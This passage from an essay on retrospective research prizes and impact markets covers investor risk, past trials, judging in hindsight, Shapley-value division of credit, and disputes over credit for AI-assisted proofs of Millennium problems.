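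But more than half of that expected prize comes from a 1% chance of winning $10 million. An investor who backed 100 similar projects would spend $8 million and have a 37% chance that none reached the upper tier. In that case, the other prizes would bring in only about $7 million on average, even if the funder paid in full. Investors would need hundreds of projects, or much better judgement than their rivals, to be confident of making a profit.

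A researcher who sells the whole claim also has no further financial reason to do the work well. She could keep a share, and the investor could check on her progress, much as a grant-maker would. Unlike a grant-maker, the investor loses money on a bad choice.

Trials so far have been small. In 2022 the organisers of one offered about $10,000 for the impact of posts published that May and June on the Effective Altruism Forum. Authors could negotiate the price or sell only a percentage of the impact. The organisers warned them not to accept investments in advance, because that might break securities law, so the trial tested buying finished work but not raising money for new work. In 2023 the blogger Scott Alexander and the team behind Manifund let forecasting projects raise money from investors at the start, and offered $20,000 to pay for the projects' impact later. Trials of this size can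 show whether the procedure works, but not whether investors would support someone through years of research.

The 2022 trial showed how hard the idea is to explain. Its organisers had found that few people read their long explanations, so they cut a section about risks from the announcement. A critic replied that readers would now expect payment for anything that turned out well, even if it had been reckless.

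The critic worried about projects such as one with a 10% chance of doing $10 million worth of good and a 90% chance of doing $5 million worth of harm. On average, it does $3.5 million of net harm. But the investor doesn't have to pay for the harm, so the claim is worth $1 million on average and the project attracts money.

The organisers' rule against this was to pay nothing for work that was harmful in expectation before it began, and never more than the work's expected value at that time. The exclusion is sensible, although judges who know the outcome will find it hard to apply fairly. But capping payment at expected value would badly underpay risky research. A project with a 10% chance of producing 500 units, and otherwise nothing, has an expected value of 50 units. Under the cap, it would be paid for only 50 units if it succeeded, and so for 5 units on average. A prize funder should keep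 the exclusion for work that was harmful in expectation, but drop the cap.

### Luck, influence and the judges' own interests

Judging in hindsight rewards luck, which people often object to. If two researchers take the same well-judged gamble, one may win $10 million and the other $100,000. This is hard on the less lucky one, but it doesn't distort the incentive, because both faced the same odds when they chose the project. Judges who tried to remove luck would have to reconstruct how promising each idea had looked, and would lose most of the information they had waited for. Grants and investors are better ways to protect researchers from bad luck.

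Mistaking influence for worth is a more serious problem. A confused paper can mislead hundreds of people and be cited by all of them. Prize committees already look beyond citation counts. Agarwal and colleagues found that Nobel and Turing Award winners are rarely among the most cited 1% of researchers in their fields. In *Intellectual Prestige Futures*, another Overcoming Bias post, Hanson proposes asking historians how influential somebody should have been if others had been fairer about whom they listened to. Pushing people towards false conclusions might count against an author.

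That standard would let a neglected paper win, but historians would have to imagine what would have happened if people had read it. For a fixed-schedule prize, a good neglected paper also has little counterfactual value, because nobody used it. The funder would have to decide whether to pay for what an insight did or for what it could have done. Paying for what it could have done protects researchers whose colleagues overlook their work, and the funder could recover some of the value by publicising the paper with the award.

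Later judges may also have a stake in the verdict. A commenter on *Shoulda-Listened Futures* doubted that an American loyalist of the 1770s would get a fairer hearing today than at the time, since later generations admire the people who won the argument. Alignment is a small field, and after ten years the researchers who developed the winning approach may be running its laboratories and training the judges.

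Hanson has partial answers. The historians would divide a fixed total of attention among papers, so they could raise one paper's share only by lowering others'. Each historian might also face a one-in-three chance that later historians would re-examine their verdicts, with the original historian's money and reputation at stake. This should discourage favouritism that a later generation could detect, but not a bias that lasts for generations.

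He also suggests that a funder could test the value of waiting now by hiring several independent teams of historians to rank the same research from 30 to 300 years ago. If the teams disagreed as much as conference reviewers do, waiting would have helped much less than its supporters hope.

### Splitting one prize among several people

Nobel committees can name at most three winners for each prize. The epidemiologist John Ioannidis told Scientific American that this may skew which research they honour, since they may pass over a result if they can't pick out three people responsible for it. A fixed schedule doesn't have to limit the number of winners, but it needs a rule for dividing the money among them.

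Suppose Nadia states a problem clearly, Marco invents a method for it, and Priya uses the method to prove a result. The finished insight is worth 60 units and earns $1 million. Nadia's statement alone would have been worth 6 units. Her statement and Marco's method, without a proof, would have been worth 18 units, and her statement and Priya's efforts, without the method, would have been worth 12. Without the problem, Marco and Priya would have produced nothing.

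Paying each of them their full counterfactual value would cost too much. The insight would lose all 60 units of its value without Nadia, 48 without Marco, and 42 without Priya. The payments would therefore total 150 units for an insight worth 60.

The economist and mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a division that always adds up. Imagine the contributors arriving one at a time, and credit each with the value they add to what is already there. Then average over every possible order:

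| Order of arrival | Nadia adds | Marco adds | Priya adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia, Marco, Priya | 6 | 12 | 42 |
| Nadia, Priya, Marco | 6 | 48 | 6 |
| Marco, Nadia, Priya | 18 | 0 | 42 |
| Marco, Priya, Nadia | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Priya, Nadia, Marco | 12 | 48 | 0 |
| Priya, Marco, Nadia | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 27 | 18 | 15 |

Nadia gets $450,000, Marco $300,000 and Priya $250,000. A prize for whoever finished the proof would have given Priya everything.

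The division changes if finishing becomes easy. If an AI company independently produced the same proof in the same week, Priya and the company would each get 4 units, or about $67,000. Nadia's share would rise to 31 units and Marco's to 21. As AI systems get better at completing other people's plans, this rule gives more of the money to the people who posed the problem and found the approach.

Dividing the credit would also give researchers a reason to publish partial results, because they would share in any prize for work that built on those results. In Carnehl and Schneider's model, this sort of reward makes very novel work worth attempting.

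The shares are less exact than they look, because judges have to estimate what every possible group of contributors would have achieved. That takes seven estimates for three contributors and 1,023 for ten. People can also exploit the rule. If two contributions are both essential, each earns half, but an author who splits one of them into two essential papers under different names raises their combined share to two-thirds. A funder could treat closely related papers as one contribution, consider only the three or four most important contributions, and accept rough shares such as a half, a third and a sixth. It should also limit how far back judges look, since discoveries build on much older work.

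### Who gets credit for an AI's proof

Earlier contributors can easily be overlooked, as happened in the autumn of 2026. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, accepted OpenAI's proof of half of the Yang–Mills problem but said that the earlier work it rests on "is not properly credited". Checking by computer that each step of a proof follows from the last doesn't show where the ideas came from.

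It also doesn't check whether the theorem is the right one. The formal statement that OpenAI first offered was a little too weak to show that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. Douglas and colleagues had to write stronger tests, which the proof passed.

They had held back OpenAI's material while they checked it, and other scientists objected. In their statement of 25 November, they defended a short, fixed delay so that a result and an account of what it establishes could be published together. But they agreed that the group applying such a policy shouldn't also set it, and they released everything they were still withholding, marked as unassessed. A prize funder can avoid this dispute by letting entrants publish whenever they like and delaying only the payment.

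The Navier–Stokes proof led to a more bitter dispute. The Pioneer's *OpenAI’s maths breakthrough claim has become a fight over credit and trust* (2026) recounts that Buckmaster and Alpöge had worked privately on related equations for about a year with the help of several AI systems. OpenAI said it put its agents to work on 1 September, after hearing rumours that somebody had solved two Millennium problems, and had its proof by 5 September. Buckmaster alleged that the company had learned of the pair's progress and adopted their method. Scientific American reports that OpenAI's proof followed a similar method, but that Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI denied that the pair's work had influenced it.

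Outsiders can't settle this from public statements. A prize funder could make such disputes easier to resolve by letting researchers deposit dated, confidential drafts with the trustee who holds the money. The drafts would show who had which idea first, but not whether anyone copied it.

Even a rumour can be a contribution, because a company that hears a problem has probably been solved knows where to direct its agents, which may save it months of trying the wrong problems. If the rumours came from the pair's progress, they might get a share under Shapley's rule even if OpenAI never saw their work. The pair had predecessors too. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *AI May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*, Buckmaster attributed much of his success to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, and said that Martínez-Zoroa deserved a Fields Medal.

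Researchers also disagree about whether the AI system belongs among the authors. Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026) discusses this question, which came up in physics in February after Andrew Strominger and other physicists made a discovery with an enhanced version of ChatGPT. Strominger had been unimpressed by earlier versions, whose clever-sounding answers failed under scrutiny.

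A prize funder doesn't have to settle who counts as an author. A byline identifies who did the work and who is responsible for its mistakes, while a prize is meant to encourage someone to do more. Listing an AI system on a paper may be the honest way to describe how people found a result, but the money still has to go to people or companies.

Each contributor's share should depend on who else could have done their part. If a researcher gets a proof by typing a well-known problem into a public model, thousands of others could have done the same, and her share should be close to zero. If she noticed a problem that nobody else had thought to pose, most of the value may be hers. A company with an unreleased model may be the only one able to finish a proof this month, but if its rivals will catch up by spring, it has brought the result forward by only a few months.

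To divide the credit, judges need to know how a result was produced. The rules could require entrants to name the AI systems they used, keep a full record of their instructions to those systems, and search for earlier work that the systems may have drawn on without citing it. The funder could then pay most of the prize immediately and hold back perhaps a fifth for a year to pay any contributors the entrants missed.
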